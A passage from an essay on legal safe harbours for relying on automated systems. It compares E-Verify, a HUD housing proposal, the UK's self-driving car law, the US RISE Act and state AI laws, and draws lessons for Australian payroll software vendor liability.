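American employers must examine documents that show each new worker's identity and right to work in the country, and record the details on a form. E-Verify is a government website that compares those details with federal immigration and social security records. Federal law does not require most private employers to use it, though some states require it.

Congress created the scheme in the Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996 and offered employers legal protection as a reason to join. If an employer follows the procedures and the system confirms a worker, the law presumes that the employer did not knowingly hire someone without permission to work. The government can rebut this presumption, for example with evidence that the manager knew the worker was using someone else's papers. A separate clause protects employers from civil and criminal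 liability for acting in good faith on information from the system.

The presumption probably adds less than it seems to, because the offence requires knowledge and an honest employer already had a good answer to the charge. Like Australia's code for small businesses, it mostly reassures people who were unlikely to be punished.

The employer still has to look at the worker's documents, and for some of them compare the photograph with the one on the screen. If the system can't match the worker's details, the employer has to tell him in private and let him contest the result. If he does, he has eight federal working days to contact the responsible agency. Until the case ends, the employer may not dismiss him, suspend him or cut his pay because of the mismatch. An employer that keeps a worker on after a final failure to match is presumed to have broken the law.

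In *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009), written for the government, the research company Westat estimated that E-Verify cleared about 54 per cent of the unauthorised workers whom employers ran through it, with a plausible range of 37 to 64 per cent. The main cause was identity fraud. The system can confirm that a name and number belong to someone who may work, but not that the worker being checked is that person.

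High overall accuracy can hide how many unauthorised workers a system clears. If 60 of every 1,000 new workers were unauthorised, the system would clear about 32 of them but still be right about nearly 97 per cent of the thousand. The overall accuracy of payroll software can mislead in the same way if most pay slips are simple and the errors are concentrated among night-shift workers.

The 54 per cent gives critics of safe harbours only limited evidence of what happens when a machine's approval settles the matter, because Westat did not compare employers who had the presumption with similar employers who lacked it. A personnel officer who studied a borrowed but genuine document might also have been fooled. The law also discourages extra checks, because an employer that demands more documents than the form requires can be liable for discrimination, whereas a payroll officer can recalculate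 a pay slip without that risk. The estimate is also old, and the government has since extended photo matching.

The right to contest a mismatch is the most useful part for payroll. It works because a worker whom the system wrongly rejects knows at once and has every reason to object. When the system wrongly clears someone, nobody who knows about it wants to complain. An underpaid worker would object if she knew. To help her find out, a payroll safe harbour could require the employer to give her a pay slip that shows each rule applied to her hours, and to answer her query by a fixed date.

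### Housing

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in renting, selling and lending on grounds such as race, religion and disability. A landlord can break it unintentionally by using a policy that looks neutral but excludes far more people of one race, if the landlord can't justify the policy. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Disparate impact matters for software because many landlords and lenders use scores that another company calculates.

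In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed three new defences for people accused of discriminating through a model. The first would have protected a landlord or lender who could show that they were using the model as intended, that they had not chosen its inputs and methods, and that a recognised third party that sets industry standards had produced or distributed it. The second would have protected a defendant who could show that none of the inputs stood in for race or another protected trait and that the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk. The third would have covered a model that a neutral expert had validated.

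Suppose a landlord's screening score rejects 40 per cent of black applicants and 20 per cent of white ones. Without the third-party defence, he would have to justify using the score, and the applicants could still win by showing that a fairer method would serve him as well. With the defence, his only remaining duty would be to use the score as its vendor intended. If he did, he could end the case against him by attributing the score to the vendor, and he would face no penalty and owe the rejected applicants no compensation.

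HUD reasoned that an applicant should sue the company that controls the model, since a landlord might not be able to see inside it or change it. Employers make the same complaint about payroll code, and it has some force. Opponents, including civil rights groups, replied that nobody would then test for discrimination. The landlord would have no reason to, because the defence did not require a test. The vendor does not let the flats, so it might well dispute that the Act applied to it.

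Discrimination is also much harder to detect than a wrong wage. A single pay slip can show a missing loading, but a single rejection shows almost nothing, and a landlord with thirty applicants a year could not tell a biased score from chance. The vendor has data on thousands of applicants, so shielding the landlord would have been acceptable only if the vendor had a firm duty to test for discrimination, which the defence did not impose. The neutral-expert defence at least encouraged someone to examine the model. But the expert mainly had to confirm that the model predicted well and used no close substitute for a protected trait, and a model can meet both conditions and still exclude one group far more often than others.

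HUD dropped the third-party defence from its final rule in September 2020, saying it was too early to deal with algorithms so directly. The final rule kept a different defence for policies that predict risk, regardless of who made them. A federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the rule in October 2020 before it took effect, and in 2023 HUD returned to its 2013 rule, which has no special defence for models.

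In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete that rule as well and leave disparate impact to the courts. Deletion would not restore the 2019 protection. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act itself allows disparate impact claims, so a landlord who relied on a vendor's score would still have to defend it in court, with less official guidance on how to do so.

### Comparing the four

| Case | Who is protected | From what | What a person still has to do | What is known of the effect |
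|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax | Shops and service providers that rely on state data or certified software | The tax itself, as well as penalties | Classify products, install updates, correct a classification within ten days of notice | Nobody seems to have measured sellers' care, though the states test the software every quarter |
| Income tax | A taxpayer who convinces a court that she took care | The penalty, but not the tax or interest | Enter the data carefully and review the return | The defence usually fails, and its effect on care is unknown |
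| E-Verify | Employers who follow the procedure | A finding that they knowingly hired an unauthorised worker, and liability for acting in good faith on the result | Examine documents and let the worker contest a mismatch | The system cleared about 54 per cent of unauthorised workers, with no comparison group |
| Housing proposal of 2019 | Landlords and lenders who used a recognised third party's model | The whole claim for disparate impact | Use the model as its maker intended | None, since it never took effect |

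The housing proposal fits the critics' argument best, because it would have freed landlords from liability for the result without asking anyone else to look for errors. But it supports the argument only in theory, since no landlord ever had the protection and nobody could observe whether it made them less careful. The E-Verify figure is striking, but it is weak evidence for the critics' argument because there is nothing to compare it with.

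The sales tax scheme is the most awkward case for the critics. It offers broader protection than any Australian proposal for approved software, yet the states and the software firms took over the checking. It might even have improved, since a small shop could never have tested rates in thousands of districts. The critics can fairly answer that nobody tests how a shop classifies its products, and that the states would test less carefully if someone else were losing the money.

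The income tax cases show that a legal system can refuse a general software excuse without people giving up software, which weakens the case for a safe harbour. But the court has excused a careful taxpayer's isolated mistake at least once, so employers who have tried as hard as Olsen did can fairly ask for the same treatment.

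## Liability shields for drivers and users of AI

The rules in tax, immigration and housing mostly protect people who relied on a calculation, a score or a record check. Lawmakers must also decide who is responsible when a machine drives a car or advises a professional. The UK protects the person using the system. A bill in the US Senate would protect the company that made the system, and several US states have considered protecting firms that follow a recognised standard.

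### The UK's protection for the person in the driving seat

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role called the user-in-charge, a person who is in a position to control a car while an approved self-driving feature drives it. She generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. The protection can continue after she takes the wheel. If the car enters a bend too fast and she then takes over and drives as well as a careful and competent driver could, she is not guilty of an offence that results from the car's speed.

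The Act treats her as the driver for most other purposes. She can still commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed, because the protection does not cover her condition or qualifications. She is also responsible for unpaid tolls, and for illegal parking if she leaves the car. She loses the protection if she tampers with the car so that the feature works somewhere the government has not approved.

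Her main duty is to respond to a transition demand, a signal from the car to take control within a set period. If the car gives her ten seconds' warning before roadworks and she ignores it, her protection ends after the tenth second. But the car must also be able to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond, for instance by pulling over. If it fails to meet that requirement and an offence results, she keeps her protection. In a criminal trial she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the period had not run out, so she would probably need the car's records.

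The Act is designed to allow less human supervision. Under its definition, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A car that is safe only while somebody monitors it therefore can't be approved as self-driving.

This approach comes from a three-year investigation by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, published as *Automated Vehicles* (2022). The commissions wanted a clear line between driver assistance, however good, and self-driving (McCormick, 2022, *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*). According to vLex's *The Law Commissions' Joint Report*, a self-driving car "must be safe even if a human user is not monitoring" the road or the vehicle.

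There is a good argument for shielding drivers from liability. Someone supervising a car that nearly always drives well will probably stop paying attention, and she may have only a second to correct a rare mistake. Punishing her for missing it would do little for safety, and it would let manufacturers sell cars that are safe only under perfect supervision. If the law treats the car as unsupervised, the manufacturer has to build one that is safe without supervision.

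In return, every approved vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the legal standard. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The government must write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It can require the company to hand over data, investigate why a car broke a traffic rule, and suspend or withdraw approval after a single infraction. According to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, sanctions include fines and orders to provide redress, and false safety information can lead to criminal liability if someone dies or is seriously injured.

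Injured people can still be compensated when the driver is protected. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* explains that a 2018 law had already made insurers responsible for compensating victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. For payroll errors, the equivalent compensation is back pay.

The Act also covers a case that Kate Carnell's plan for Australian payroll software did not settle. A driver keeps her protection if the government withdraws her vehicle's approval and she could not reasonably have known. Under a similar rule, a café owner whose payroll program lost its accreditation would keep her protection until she could reasonably be expected to know.

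Nobody yet knows how drivers will respond to the protection. In May 2026 the official text of the Act still marked the approval scheme as not in force, and nobody can be a user-in-charge until the government has approved a vehicle.

### A US bill to protect AI developers

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2025, takes the opposite approach. It would protect AI developers from civil liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or accountant, uses their product to serve a client and the product makes an error.

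To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product, and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, the test results and the product's limitations, and the model specification sets out the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer could leave out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limitations, how it fails and which uses it suits.

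The protection would cover errors whose harm a reasonable developer could have foreseen, because the bill's definition of an error includes them, but it would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. A developer that learned of a serious new fault would have 30 days to update its documents. If it discovered the fault on 1 March and a client suffered a loss on 20 March, the developer would normally still be immune.

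The bill would leave the professional answerable to the client. Senator Cynthia Lummis' office stressed in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals keep the legal duty to verify the system's outputs and stand behind their advice. This division is reasonable in some ways, because an accountant knows her client's affairs and decides when to use the tool, while the developer may never learn what she used it for.

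It is less clear that the bill would make the accountant check more. Suppose an AI tool wrongly tells her that a client qualifies for a tax break, and the client loses $100,000. Without the bill, a court might put 40 per cent of the fault on the developer, but under the bill the client could not recover that $40,000 from the developer. Depending on the state's law, either the accountant would have to pay it or the client would bear the loss. The accountant would have more reason to check only if she had to pay. In both cases, the developer would have less reason to prevent the error.

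The bill might also encourage checking because it defines a professional partly as someone who uses independent judgement when working with AI. A client could argue that an accountant who pasted in the tool's answer without reading it was not acting as a professional under this definition, so the developer should lose its immunity. If courts accepted this argument, developers would have a reason to design tools whose answers professionals check. The bill's drafters may not have intended this reading.

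The professional also has to be able to find the error. A lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a case cited by a chatbot exists. A doctor will find it much harder to tell whether software has overlooked something on a scan if she can't see it herself. She might learn from a model card that the tool misses 3 per cent of tumours, but not which patients have the missed ones. According to the bill's findings, many AI systems are so opaque that professionals find it difficult to judge when to use them. Disclosure would help with that decision, but much less with checking a particular answer.

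In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the blame for a failure falls on a person who had little control over the automated system that failed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators took much of the blame, although a control room light had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

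Elish's idea only partly applies to the RISE Act. A professional who could have caught the error with ordinary care deserves some of the blame, and the bill still lets her argue that she took such care. But if she did take care and the developer is immune, the client may have nobody to claim compensation from.

The bill was due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, it was still in a Senate committee in June 2026.

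### Protection for following a standard

Texas, Colorado and California have all considered rewarding firms that follow a recognised standard or pass an audit. Only Texas has such a defence in force, and following the standard is not enough on its own.

#### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. Among other things, it bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or to encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that a firm can't correct.

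The law presumes that a defendant used reasonable care until the attorney general proves otherwise. This probably changes little, because the main bans depend on intent, so a careless firm would not break them anyway. Employers who use E-Verify get a presumption of innocent hiring that has much the same weakness.

Another defence, which could matter more, protects a firm that discovers the violation through testing, through feedback from someone else, or by following a state agency's guidelines. A firm can also rely on its own internal review, but only if it substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The defence therefore does not protect a firm that adopts the framework but never finds the violation.

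The Texas defence rewards firms for finding errors but does not expressly require them to correct those errors. A separate rule requires firms to correct them within 60 days, but only after the attorney general has sent a notice. If the defence were copied word for word into payroll law, it might protect a café owner who read a worker's complaint about a missing $40 and did nothing. A court would probably resist that result, but a drafter could prevent it by adding the words "and corrects".

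#### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI law offered a stronger version, which would have let a firm defend itself by proving that it had found and corrected a violation and was following a recognised risk framework. The state repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect, after complaints that it was too burdensome and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, reports that the new act replaces this defence with a period in which firms can correct a breach.

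The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a flat. If a firm can fix a breach, the attorney general must give it 60 days to do so before suing, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This rule expires in 2030. It applies to the act's own duties, such as telling people that an automated system was involved, and does not protect a firm from discrimination claims.

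The act provides no shield against such claims. Complying with it is not a defence under any other law, and neither is having used an automated system. A court must divide the fault between the developer and the firm using the system according to how much each was to blame. The developer is not liable if the firm used the system in a way the developer neither intended nor documented.

The act also prevents the two from undoing this division by contract. A term that makes one of them cover the other's liability for the other's part in the discrimination is void, though either can still buy insurance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) advises firms to review their vendor contracts for this reason.

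A person who receives an unfavourable decision can ask for human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, must have authority to change the decision, and must look at the primary evidence without defaulting to the system's output. For a pay slip, that evidence would be the timesheet and the award. This would be a good definition of a check for a payroll safe harbour. However, the act probably does not cover ordinary payroll software, because it excludes narrow data-processing tasks that involve no prediction about a person.

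The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May 2026 that xAI could still delay it by winning a court order.

#### California

California's SB 813 began as a plan for private bodies to certify AI systems. A summary of an earlier version in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* suggests that certification might have protected developers in lawsuits over certified models. Such protection would have been close to a safe harbour for approved software.

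The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such protection. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. A state agency must set criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Companies don't have to hire one. A recognised organization can take payment from a company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

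In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can therefore give the audit some weight and still find the company liable. This resembles the penalty factor Tanda proposed for Australian employers, except that it applies to liability as well as to the amount a company pays. An audit could also count against a company that ignored its findings. At the same time, Newsom signed a companion bill creating a public register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

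The signed text avoids the cliff effect because an audit never guarantees protection. However, a company can't know beforehand how much its audit will count.

### Who can prevent the error?

| Law or bill | Latest known status | Who gets protection | Who is answerable instead | What checking it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* | Passed, with the approval scheme not in force in May 2026 | The person in the driving seat, from driving offences | The authorised company, while insurers compensate victims | None while the car drives, but she must take over when the car signals |
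| US RISE Act | In a Senate committee in June 2026 | Developers that publish the required documents | The professional, if she was at fault | Nothing new, though professional duties remain |
| Texas AI law | In force since January 2026 | Firms that discover their own violations | Nobody under this law | Testing, review or attention to feedback |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Signed in May 2026, due to apply from January 2027 | Nobody, apart from 60 days to correct some breaches | Developers and users, according to fault | Human review when a person asks, if commercially reasonable |
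| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody | Whoever would be liable anyway | None, because audits are voluntary |

The UK's approach suggests that a shield removing a person's reason to supervise a machine is defensible only if someone else who can prevent the error takes on the liability. In the UK, the driver can stop watching because the authorised company controls how the car drives, must have the money to meet its obligations, and can lose its approval.

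Both parts of the test are necessary. The RISE Act leaves somebody liable, but that person may be unable to see the error. Under HUD's abandoned housing proposal, the vendor could have prevented the error but had no firm duty to do so. Certified sales tax software meets both parts, because the software firm and the state each pay for their own mistakes.

Someone who cared only about the total number of errors could reject this test, because a shield might still help workers overall if it persuaded enough employers to stop calculating pay by hand. Nobody has measured how many employers a shield would persuade.

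### Payroll vendors and their liability caps

Most of the Australian proposals for approved payroll software fail the test because they would remove the employer's civil penalty without imposing it on the vendor. The vendor would then face only the employer's claim under their contract.

Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability, commonly at the previous year's fees. Suppose the hypothetical café pays $200 a month for its payroll program under a contract with such a cap, and a coding defect costs it $70,000 in repairs and civil penalties, not counting wages it owed anyway. Even if the law let the café pass on the whole loss, it could recover only $2,400 from the vendor, about 3 per cent.

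A safe harbour would remove the $60,000 penalty but would not increase the $2,400 that the vendor could owe each café. If the same defect affected 700 cafés, their workers would be underpaid by $33.6 million, and the vendor would owe its customers at most $1.68 million, even if every café claimed. The vendor would still lose customers if the defect became public, but neither it nor the cafés would have much financial reason to look for the defect.

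A contractual liability cap gives the vendor much of the protection the RISE Act would, without requiring it to disclose anything. A small employer that can't read the code or negotiate the terms is already close to Elish's crumple zone. This is the best argument for giving employers some relief, but it is a weaker argument for relief that leaves the vendor's position unchanged.

Australian courts can strike out unfair terms in standard contracts with small businesses, so they might strike out a very low cap on liability. But the café would have to sue to find out, and few small businesses would sue over $10,000 in repair costs.

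Lawmakers could instead penalize the vendor directly. An employer that used approved software correctly would pay no civil penalty for the vendor's coding defects and late updates, and the vendor would pay one to the government. A liability cap in the café's contract with the vendor would not limit that penalty. The law would also need a rule like Colorado's voiding any term that passed the vendor's penalty back to the café, because otherwise vendors would add one to their standard terms.

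Other details of the UK's Act could also be adapted. A vendor would have to show that it could afford the penalty, perhaps through insurance, before its product was approved. When it discovered a fault, it would have to tell every customer, much as a car issues a transition demand. An employer would then have a fixed period to install the correction before losing its protection.

Making the vendor liable need not cost much. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year of a defect that led to a $7 million penalty, the vendor would pay an average of $70,000 a year, or $100 for each of 700 cafés. A café would pay $1,000 a year, ten times as much, for somebody to recalculate five pay slips each quarter. A small vendor might still find the risk too great, and some vendors might stop supporting the most complicated awards.

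Payroll is also easier to supervise than driving. The UK stopped expecting drivers to supervise self-driving cars because they would have to stay alert for hours and react within a second. A payroll officer can spend half an hour on a pay slip and repay a missing $40 a week later. She can also find errors that the vendor cannot, such as an out-of-date classification. There is therefore no good reason to end an employer's supervision altogether, even if the vendor accepts liability for its own code.

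If a shield covered only the vendor's mistakes, the employer would still have much of its reason to check. The café would still face a penalty for recording the wrong hours, choosing the wrong classification or changing a setting wrongly. Recalculating a few pay slips and confirming the details with the workers would catch most of those mistakes and usually reveal a fault in the vendor's code too.
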